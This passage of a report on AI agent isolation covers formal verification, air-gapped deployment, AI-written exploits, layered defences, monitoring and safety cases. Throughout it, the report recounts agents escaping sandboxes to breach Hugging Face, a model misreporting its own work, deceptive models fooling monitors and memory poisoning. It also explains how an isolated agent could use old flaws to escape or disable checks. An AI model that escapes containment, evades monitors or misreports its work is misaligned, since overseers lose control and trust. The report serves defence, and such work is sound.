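The Pentagon's research agency DARPA tested this approach on vehicles in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which began in 2012. One of the vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Engineers ran seL4 on its mission computer and put less trustworthy software, including an ordinary Linux system, in separate compartments.

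In 2015 DARPA gave a team of professional hackers six weeks to attack the helicopter's systems. They started with control of one compartment, roughly like a misbehaving agent in a sandbox. They could crash the software in that compartment, but they could not get out or interfere with the helicopter's flight.

The trial is better evidence than an ordinary break-in test because its result agreed with a proof. But the attackers had only six weeks and could not tamper with the chips. The helicopter also ran a fixed set of programs with known connections between them. An agent that installs new packages every hour is much harder to confine this way, because each new service it uses may need permissions that no one has examined.

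### Whether AI lowers the cost of proofs

*Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (Society Speaks, 2026) summarizes a RAND study, published in June 2026, of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. The answer depends largely on cost. Two ways to limit that cost are to leave less to prove, as in RAND's secure inference data centre, and to have AI models write the proofs.

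The owner does not have to trust the model, because a small program checks every step of a proof, whoever wrote it, and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The checker is far simpler than the model, so this arrangement meets the third premise.

RAND is funding a trial called HighVoltage, run by Galois and Math, Inc. It targets about 1,200 lines of Linux kernel code that set up encrypted connections for WireGuard, a widely used program for private networks. At seL4's rate, the proof would take one person about 18 months. Galois' *High Voltage* suggests that AI could reduce such work from person-years to person-days. The trial is still testing that hypothesis. The two companies are using different proof tools on the same code, and they count either a finished proof or a precise account of the obstacles as a success. Even a finished proof would cover only a tiny part of Linux.

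If proofs became easy to produce, the difficulty would shift to the specification. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026), an experience report, notes that a proof covers every input but only the property that the engineer specified. If the specification of a package service requires it to deliver the right files but does not forbid other outside requests, a model could write a flawless proof for a service that still lets agents reach outside systems. A person has to notice the omission. An AI model could also draft the specification, but the proof checker cannot verify that the draft matches what the owner wanted.

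*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three reasons why verified software is rare. The tools are incomplete, using them is expensive, and people may not adopt a verified program even when one exists. Models that write proofs would mainly reduce the expense. They might also help build the missing tools, but an owner whose systems depend on an unverified program would still have to replace it with a verified one.

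Leaving code unverified is becoming riskier because AI speeds up the search for flaws. RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) calls for practitioners to meet in four-to-six-week cycles to produce guidance on using the same AI capabilities for defence. OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws in a commercial package service within weeks, so an owner should expect agents to find flaws in the large, unverified programs that surround those agents.

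### Proofs about the physical world

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending formal proof from small kernels to advanced AI and the machines it controls. People would write the safety requirements, AI would find designs and proofs that satisfy them, and a simple checker would verify the proofs. Special hardware would run only programs that came with a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro's central argument is that even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. They consider this approach the only path to AI guaranteed to be safe.

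Andrew Dickson disputes this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof concerns symbols and applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. The threats that worry people most involve living things and societies, which are too complex to model in the necessary detail. No one can measure their starting conditions precisely enough for a proof to predict what will happen.

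Engineers might prove that the software in a DNA synthesis machine never makes a sequence on a given list. They would still have to trust the sensors, the chemistry and the people with access to the machine, but they could test each of these. Proving that the machine never makes anything able to start an epidemic would require a formal description of how every possible organism behaves in the human body, which nobody has. An attacker could therefore order a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list, even though the proof is valid.

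Dickson is more convincing about broad harms such as epidemics. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that even a very capable agent can't do something impossible, but a proof shows only that an action is impossible in the model of the world that people wrote down. Their approach is more promising for narrower claims. In the HACMS trial, a proof about memory and messages protected a helicopter in flight without having to cover conditions such as the weather.

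Specifications can also fail when they involve no biology or physics. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a formal policy is correct if it gives the same decision as the owner's instructions in every situation the agent can reach. Nobody can check this directly because the instructions are written in ordinary language, which is ambiguous.

The paper also points out that removing a permission from an explicit policy cannot allow anything the policy previously blocked, provided that enforcement stays correct and the meaning of the rules does not change. Retraining a model offers no such guarantee, because it may fix one fault and introduce another. An owner who is unsure about a specification can therefore tighten it without reopening old gaps, although each restriction may also stop the agent from doing legitimate work.

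## What isolation costs

The fourth premise of the argument for safety by construction is that the isolated system remains useful. An owner who disconnects a machine gives up quick updates, outside help and some of the newest models, and needs extra equipment and staff. The choice of models has improved since 2025, but late updates have become more dangerous.

### Weaker models

An owner who wants to run a model without its developer's involvement usually needs one with published weights. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That figure may understate the gap, which was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability. This is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

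In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The best open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October. The two organizations used different tests, so these figures do not show that the gap has widened again.

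Public tests probably make open models look better than they are. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compares scores on two programming tests. On the public test, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0. On the test CAISI keeps private, they scored 41.7 and 78.0. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. An owner should therefore try a model on the organization's own work before deciding it is good enough.

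Open models will be good enough for many jobs. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. But the largest open models need a server with several AI chips. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models within a year, so an owner with one workstation may be about a year behind the best closed models.

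Open models may also be easier to hijack. None of the public attacks that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2, but the model withstood fewer rounds of adaptive attack than closed American models did. An owner who runs an open model in-house may therefore have a stronger boundary around an agent that is more likely to be hijacked and try to get past it.

### Closed models on isolated hardware

Some owners can avoid the lag by licensing a closed model. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* reported in 2025 that Gemini would be the first leading closed model available on customers' premises, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer their latest models this way. Google released the air-gapped version in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025).

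Sambi (2026) explains in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* that the air-gapped version runs on Google-supplied hardware and supports Google's Flash models, which are smaller and faster than its largest ones. IT Brief Australia reports that Google says it cannot shut this version down remotely. The customer still depends on Google for the hardware, the model and updates to both.

Buyers should check whose premises a seller means by "on-premises". Cirrascale (2026) advertises Gemini "on-premises" in its own data centres, where the customer does not physically control the hardware.

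The US government uses several arrangements:

- Major companies' models already work in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The planned training would take place in accredited data centres.
- Palantir supplies NVIDIA's open Nemotron models for air-gapped systems. Agencies can train them on their own data and keep the resulting weights (Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, describes the offer).
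- BigBear.ai sells a device for work up to Top Secret level. ExecutiveBiz's *BigBear.ai Expands DOW GenAI Platform, Sunsets Ask Sage* reports that connected users can reach models in the cloud, while disconnected users have only those stored locally.
- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached agencies in August 2026 through a government-approved cloud service, as Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reports. This gives them a recent model but no isolation from its provider.

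### Late updates

When a company fixes a flaw in its software, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. They can then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw, and attack machines that have not yet installed the fix. This used to take experts weeks. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft published the fix for the flaw it used.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how quickly Anthropic's models could turn software fixes into exploits. Given 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview wrote its first working exploit in under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. Given 21 fixes for the Windows kernel, it wrote eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. The Firefox tests used the engine without the rest of the browser, and a real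 attacker would still have to find and reach a target.

Open models can now write such exploits too. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had delayed publishing the model's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. AISI points out that once a model's weights are public, people can remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor them.

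The owner of an isolated machine waits much longer than a few hours for a fix. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped appliance 1.0.7 release notes* (2026) and the notes for versions 1.0.6 and 1.0.5 list general releases on 22 May, 13 July and 4 September, 52 and 53 days apart. If Google issues no urgent fixes between releases, a fix that is ready on a random day waits about 26 days on average for the next one. If staff then take a week to scan, carry and test it, the machine stays vulnerable for an average of about 33 days after the fix is ready.

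The number of fixes is also growing. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with help from Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Staff can carry many fixes in one release, but they have less time to test each one.

Isolation also cuts off warnings about new attacks. An inward data diode can deliver them, but an owner who relies on drives carried in by hand receives them late. An outside security company or the model's developer can't monitor the system either, so the owner has to do it, perhaps with a local model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

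### Disconnection when exploits are cheap

Disconnection becomes more valuable against outsiders as exploits become easier to obtain. A hacker who has an exploit for an air-gapped machine still needs a drive or an accomplice to deliver it, and AI does not make either much easier to get. If the machine is only behind a firewall, the hacker may be able to reach it through a permitted connection, so a month's delay in patching is much more dangerous.

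Unlike an outside attacker, an agent inside the isolated machine doesn't have to get an exploit onto it. In the Windows tests, Mythos Preview had no network access and started from an ordinary user's account, much like an agent in a sandbox. An isolated agent with similar skills could use an old flaw to escape its sandbox and read other users' files, or to disable the program that checks its output. It still couldn't send anything over a network, because there isn't one. The owner should therefore prioritize fixes for the sandbox, the kernel and the programs that open imported files. Staff should also keep new updates out of the agent's reach until they have installed them, because updates reveal the flaws they fix.

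Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that AI gives defenders a chance to win "decisively" by finding flaws before attackers do. If this is right, future software will need fewer urgent fixes. The owner of an isolated system benefits only after installing that software, and until then runs old versions whose flaws are becoming public faster. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says the company usually keeps bug reports private for several months to protect people who update slowly. Secrecy helps less when a model can work out the flaw from the fix.

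### Owning a server or renting a model

Whether local hardware saves money depends mainly on how heavily the owner uses it. Suppose an organization wants to run GLM-5.2 and can either buy a server or pay for each token. The rental price comes from AISI, which estimated that a test using 100 million tokens would cost $46 at Z.ai's advertised prices, or $0.46 per million. The other figures are assumptions for illustration:

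- The server has eight AI chips, costs $400,000 and lasts four years, so it costs $100,000 a year.
- Electricity and cooling cost $10,000 a year.
- Maintenance takes half the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year.
- The server can process 30,000 tokens a second, counting text read and written in the same proportions as in AISI's test. That is about 946 billion a year.

The server therefore costs $210,000 a year. At $0.46 per million tokens, renting costs the same once usage reaches about 457 billion tokens a year, which is 48 per cent of the server's capacity.

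| Use of the server's capacity | Cost per million tokens, owned | Cost per million tokens, rented |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.22 | $0.46 |
| 25% | $0.89 | $0.46 |
| 48% | $0.46 | $0.46 |
| 80% | $0.28 | $0.46 |

An office that uses the server only during a 40-hour week cannot use more than 24 per cent of its capacity, so it would need to run work overnight to break even. The rental price matters just as much. AISI's figure for another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was only $1.19 per 100 million tokens. To match that price, the server would have to process about 19 times as many tokens as it can.

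Isolation can also raise labour costs. If carrying updates and checking logs takes two full-time engineers, the yearly cost rises to $510,000, and renting is cheaper even when the server is fully used.

The calculation leaves out the value of keeping the data in the building. At 10 per cent use, renting would cost about $44,000 a year, so the owner pays about $166,000 extra for control of the data. That may be worthwhile for a hospital but not for a company that mostly summarizes public documents.

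### Buildings, staff and new cryptography

A secure building adds much more to the cost. Thiergart and colleagues base their requirements on ICD 705, the US standard for rooms where people handle the most sensitive intelligence. How much of the standard applies, and so how much the building costs, depends on whether the developer wants to prevent only the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas.

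The draft sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity. Vetting ranges from basic checks to interviews with the employee and referees, and some staff accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Keeping two people in one room around the clock, as required, takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees before counting holidays and sick leave.

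In July 2024 the White House told Congress that moving US federal systems, apart from national security systems, to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. The estimate predates the deadlines in the White House's 2026 order. Connected organizations have to pay for this migration too, so only part of the expense is a cost of isolation.

### Slower research

A developer that follows the SL5 draft cannot let researchers log in from home, because even a remote office must be a Red Zone. If a training run fails at night and nobody suitable is on site, the run stays down until someone arrives. With 10,000 chips at an assumed $3 an hour each, every hour of waiting costs $30,000.

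The limits on moving weights between sites may be a greater burden. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rules may make training across sites infeasible, in which case the developer would have to build one larger site or train a smaller model.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much all this would slow research. If it slowed a developer by 10 per cent and competitors kept their pace, the developer would fall one month behind every ten months and lose a four-month lead in 40 months. At 25 per cent, the lead would last 16 months. The risk of losing a lead gives developers a reason to postpone isolation until their models seem dangerous enough to justify it, but the buildings and chips take years to prepare.

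### Unofficial routes

Staff who find isolation inconvenient may create their own connections. In 2023, senior sailors on the USS Manchester, an American warship, installed a Starlink satellite dish for private Wi-Fi and hid the network from their commanding officer for months, Navy Times reported in 2024. In 2018, the BBC reported that Russia had arrested engineers at its nuclear weapons centre in Sarov for trying to mine bitcoin on a supercomputer that was not supposed to be connected to the internet. The centre's security department noticed when the engineers tried to connect it.

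The sailors set up their connection for convenience and the engineers for money, but either kind of connection would have given an agent a way out. The Samsung leak that Viggh and Tsagaratos cite happened through ChatGPT, without any new equipment.

These cases cannot show how common workarounds are, because successful ones go undetected. Staff are probably more tempted to try them the further the approved model falls behind the one they use at home. An owner can reduce the temptation by providing a good local model, a quick procedure for importing files and a separate connected computer for web searches. Staff could still retype confidential text on that computer, so the owner also needs to look for unauthorized equipment and limit who handles the most sensitive data.

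### How much isolation each kind of work can bear

Isolation is best suited to work that uses a fixed collection of private material and produces short results, and least suited to web research. Guo and Tomlinson note that AI systems often retrieve outside information while answering a question, and that agents may share data with outside systems. The table gives the strictest arrangement under which each kind of work can probably still be done.

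| Work | Strictest workable isolation | What must still cross the boundary | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified analysis | No link, or an inward one-way link | New intelligence and updates going in; reviewed reports coming out | Older models, late updates and vetted staff |
| Hospital records | No outbound route for the agent, on a separate network segment | Test results and referrals, through software the agent does not control | A server that may stand idle, and staff to maintain it |
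| Coding assistant | No outbound route, with a fixed internal store of approved packages | New packages going in; reviewed code coming out | Delays whenever a programmer needs a new package |
| Web research | A filtered connection, with no private data on the machine | Searches going out and web pages coming in | The agent cannot combine its findings with confidential files |
| Frontier training | No outside link, with the weights confined to single sites | Screened training data going in; a limited flow of results coming out | Slower research, secure buildings and less training across sites |

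## Isolation compared with defence in depth

Even strict isolation usually lets something across the boundary, such as a reviewed report or a web search. One response is to make the boundary so strong that the agent's conduct doesn't matter. The other is defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that one failure alone does not cause harm. These layers can include training, monitoring and human review, all of which sometimes fail.

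### One boundary or several layers

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for the boundary because it treats the model as untrusted. An owner who accepts this can concentrate on a few testable components and doesn't have to start again whenever a developer releases a new model.

Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* makes the case for layers and describes four:

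- The model layer covers what developers train into the model, such as refusals.
- The safety system layer filters and logs the model's activity while it runs.
- The application layer sets the agent's permissions and determines when a person has to approve a step.
- The positioning layer tells users what the product can and cannot do.

Microsoft considers no single layer sufficient because each deals with failures that the others miss. Permissions can stop an agent from paying a stranger, for example, but they don't help a user who believes a wrong answer. Microsoft treats such "inappropriate reliance" as a separate threat.

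The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes two kinds of control in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). Deterministic controls, such as sandboxes and network limits, apply fixed rules. Probabilistic controls, such as classifiers trained to recognize attacks, only lower the attacker's chances. The Forum recommends using both, because detection is unreliable and fixed rules alone may leave the agent less useful than the owner wants. For example, an email agent that may write only to approved addresses can't leak anything to a stranger, but it can't answer a new customer either. If the owner allows new addresses and has a classifier screen those messages, the agent can answer the customer, but the classifier may miss a leak.

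One fixed rule in the brief stops agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't in a public index. An address with a passage from a private contract attached would not be in the index, so this rule would have blocked the attack on Ollama's web tool even though the model followed the hidden instruction. But an attacker could publish 26 ordinary pages, one for each letter, and have the agent open them in the order that spells out a secret. A classifier that detects unusual browsing would be a useful second layer against this.

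The two positions are closer than they sound. Microsoft calls the application layer decisive because it is the only one that people building an agent fully control. The position paper invokes defence in depth when it places sandboxes and information flow control behind the model's training. NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, describes dividing a system into separate parts as one element of a defence-in-depth strategy. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 controls as additions to that catalogue, and they intend the cap on outgoing traffic to prevent theft of the model's weights even if other measures fail.

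Microsoft and the position paper still disagree about what the owner may count on. Microsoft relies on all four layers together. The position paper requires the boundary to prevent every harm its policy covers by itself, and treats the agent's good conduct as a bonus.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has to get past training, monitoring and human review, and that each fails to stop it 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

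Now add a 5 per cent chance of something that defeats all three at once. If c is the chance of this shared cause, p is each layer's failure rate without it, and n is the number of layers, the chance of a breach is

c + (1 − c)pⁿ

With these numbers it is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 per cent, which is roughly fifty times the earlier figure.

| Arrangement | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
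| The same layers with a 5% chance of a shared cause | 5.1% |
| One boundary that fails 1% of the time | 1% |
| That boundary plus the three layers with their shared cause, if the boundary fails independently | 0.05% |
| The same, but half of the boundary's failures also defeat every layer | 0.53% |

A fourth layer would lower the 5.1 per cent only to 5.0, whereas halving the chance of the shared cause would lower it to 2.6. The three layers do better than the single boundary only if the chance of a shared cause is below about 0.9 per cent. The last row of the table might describe an intruder who takes over an administrator's account and switches everything off. In that case, adding the layers only halves the boundary's risk.

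The percentages also mean different things for different protections. A classifier may fail on any attempt, so an attacker can keep trying. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the 0.1 per cent chance of getting through three independent layers again becomes about 63 per cent. A fixed boundary either has a gap or doesn't, so its 1 per cent is better understood as the chance that a determined search would find one. That risk stays at 1 per cent over repeated attempts, although an owner whose boundary has a gap may lose everything through it.

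### Whether AI safety layers fail together

Defence in depth is often pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which an accident happens only when the holes line up. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined how often AI safety methods fail under the same conditions, comparing seven methods against seven conditions under which a method might fail.

Three of the methods are easy to add to current training: having people rate a model's answers, having another model rate them against written rules, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. In Dung and Mai's table, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including that the model pretends to share its developers' aims during training and that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. A developer who combines these three methods therefore gets much less protection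 than three independent layers would give.

Other combinations look better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In AI debate, two models argue in front of a human judge, who can reward one for exposing the other's deception. Representation engineering changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. According to the table, the only condition under which both fail is that the model behaves well in training but generalizes dangerously to new situations. However, nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model.

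Dung and Mai reached these results by reasoning, without experiments, and call them exploratory. Their text and table also disagree in places. For example, they write that one method, iterated amplification, may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table lists it as safe from both. The paper is good evidence that overlap is a serious possibility, but it can't be used to estimate the 5 per cent in the illustration.

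Their advice to prefer layers with different weaknesses is still sound. Suppose an existing layer fails 10 per cent of the time. Adding a second layer that fails 5 per cent of the time, but only when the first one does, leaves a 5 per cent chance that both fail. Adding a less reliable layer that fails 10 per cent of the time, independently of the first, reduces that chance to 1 per cent.

Isolation is therefore a promising addition, since removing the network connection restricts a deceptive model as much as an honest one. But Dung and Mai left containment and monitoring out of their comparison, and these may share causes of failure too. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. A more capable agent is probably also better at finding flaws in a sandbox, so a single new model could weaken both monitoring and containment.

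Using models to check models creates another possible overlap. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes three stages of OpenAI's monitoring. Probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents read the full transcript. The last two depend heavily on text that the monitored model wrote, so the same misleading explanation could fool both, though the probes might still work.

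### Human review as a layer

*Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) notes that one agent may call its tools thousands of times while a person reviews only a handful of decisions. If a reviewer checks 20 of 2,000 calls at random, the chance of checking a single harmful call is 1 per cent.

Microsoft recommends writing the conditions for review into the application's code, for instance by requiring approval of every payment to a new account. If the model decided when to ask for review, a planted instruction could persuade it that none was necessary. With the condition in code, a harmful payment always reaches a person if the programmer anticipated that kind of payment. The person may still approve it out of habit, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that such approvals may leave only an illusion of oversight.

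### How a boundary gives monitors time

A boundary can slow a theft until somebody monitoring the system notices it. Multiplying the failure rates of the boundary and the monitoring leaves out this benefit. In September 2026 a model in training reached the internet through a wrong DNS setting. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

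Suppose that model had been copying 2 terabytes of weights. Over a 10 Gbit/s link, it would have sent about two-thirds of them in those 18 minutes. Over a link capped at 1 Mbit/s, it would have sent only 135 megabytes, less than 0.01 per cent. It would have sent a 256-bit key almost instantly over either link.

Stopping the model also takes time. OpenAI says it can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. The control is built into the servers that run the models, so it works even if a research project has no stop control of its own. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident.

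OpenAI also ran the records of the Hugging Face break-in through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The figures are OpenAI's own, and its engineers knew what the incident looked like when they improved the system, so a new kind of escape could take longer to detect. An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it, which OpenAI's staff failed to do before the July attack.

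Monitoring also requires extra computing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives an estimate of 20 per cent on top of the computing needed to run the monitored models.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

An owner who combines layers of defence needs a way to judge whether they are enough together. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case can include both a claim of safety by construction and an argument that a remaining risk is small enough to accept.

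On 29 September 2026 OpenAI proposed guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for its results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three pillars:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, review the training tasks, and track whether the model recognizes that it is taking a test.
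- **Containment.** They should attack their own sandboxes with versions of the model still in training, and test every service the model could touch.
- **Monitoring.** Alerts should reach a person on call, and the system should be able to pause a run before it causes harm. Developers should store transcripts where nobody can alter them.

The automatic graders that assign rewards should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. This alignment measure also protects the monitoring, because a model whose reasoning was graded could learn to write reasoning that earned a reward while hiding its intentions, and the monitors would then read the same misleading text. Withholding the reasoning from the graders removes one possible cause of alignment and monitoring failing together.

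The guidelines don't cover deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The proposal also gives several senior managers a veto over each training run, which helps only if they don't all rely on the same mistaken report.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that they would be enough for a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He wants developers to treat an attempted escape as an incident even if the boundary stops it. The position paper does not count a blocked action as a security violation. Both views are reasonable, because the boundary prevented a breach but the attempt shows that training failed and that the model may be looking for other gaps. A developer who ignores blocked attempts will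 overestimate how much protection training provides.

### Harm through permitted outputs

The second premise of the argument for safety by construction is that harm needs a route. A route can include a person who acts on the agent's output, which keeps the premise true. But the owner can't remove the agent's answers from that route, because they are the reason for running the agent, and there may be nothing simpler than the agent that can check them.

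Isolation doesn't stop a model from giving misleading answers. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. Suppose a similar model on an air-gapped machine reports that it has checked all of a water company's maintenance records, when it has read only half. Its report contains no secrets and matches the required format, so it passes every check at the boundary, and staff who rely on it leave a faulty pump in service.

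Faulty code written in an isolated system can still do harm once people use it outside. Lotfi and colleagues describe postmark-mcp, a software package that behaved correctly for fifteen releases. Its supplier then added a single line that copied every outgoing email to an attacker, and the package reached hundreds of organizations before it was removed. The supplier in this case was malicious, but an isolated agent that wrote such a line would not need its own network connection, because the computers of the people who installed the program would make the connection.

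An agent can also damage data inside the boundary. If it may edit patient records, it can enter a wrong dose without contacting anybody. Damage to the agent's own memory may spread further. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can keep acting on a false entry long after the source is gone. Lotfi and colleagues cite research in which attackers changed an agent's behaviour by planting less than 0.1 per cent of the entries in its memory, while its ordinary answers stayed the same.

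In all these cases, the security claim again depends on an assumption about what the model will do. Training matters because an honest model is less likely to report a check it didn't do. Monitoring matters because someone can compare the model's report with a log of the files it opened and see that half the files it reported checking are missing from the log.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar shift. The company depends more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. After release, when the model has wider access, alignment and controls in the surrounding system become more important. This is sensible, but it means that the company relies most on the agent's conduct when strangers can reach it.

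### Permitted actions that add up to harm

A series of actions may break a rule even when each one is allowed and there is no attacker. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates capacity on a 5G mobile network and repeatedly lowers the priority of the share reserved for emergency services. Every change passes its own check, but the emergency share does not recover within the required time. In another example, a hospital agent speeds up several discharges, each with a good reason, and together they violate a rule on how long patients must stay under observation.

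Checking single actions is not enough, because permitted actions can add up to a harmful result. If a monitor permits any cut of up to 5 per cent, fourteen cuts of 5 per cent in a row leave less than half of the original capacity. A rule that sets a minimum for total capacity would prevent this.

Isolation in the broad sense can therefore deal with some of these harms if the reference monitor tracks earlier actions. ClawLess does this when it blocks outbound connections after an agent has read a sensitive file. But somebody has to know which total matters and write the rule. Lotfi and colleagues argue that no existing method can reliably derive such rules from the laws and standards that govern a hospital or a phone network, though their paper sets out research problems and reports no experiments.

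### Which harms isolation can prevent

Whether isolation can replace trust in an agent's conduct depends on the harm. The table assumes that the boundary works as designed.

| Harm | What isolation can do | What else the owner depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Replace trust in conduct, with no outside link or a strict hardware cap | Guards on drives, staff and buildings |
| Bulk leak of private records | Replace it, if the agent has no outbound route and exports are small | People who check what leaves |
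| Direct attacks on outside computers | Replace it, if there is no network path to them | Checks on code that people carry out |
| Leak of a password or key | Replace it only if the agent can never read the secret | A separate program that controls how the agent uses it |
| Fraudulent payment | Replace it where a trusted record confirms the payee and the amount | Accurate records |
| Deleted or altered data inside | Limit the damage | Backups, limits on editing, and conduct |
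| Faulty code that other people run | Limit the damage until the code leaves | Review, testing and conduct |
| Misleading answers | Very little | Independent checks, the reader's judgement and conduct |

The table lists weight theft and bulk leaks first because they require moving a large amount of data, which hardware can prevent or slow regardless of what the data mean. Preventing the harms near the bottom requires someone to judge whether a change, a program or a sentence is correct.

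Owners can still calculate an upper limit for some of the damage. If an agent may alter at most 100 records a day and staff compare them with a backup every week, it can corrupt no more than 700 before staff have a chance to notice. A similar limit on misleading answers would help much less, because one wrong sentence could lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug.
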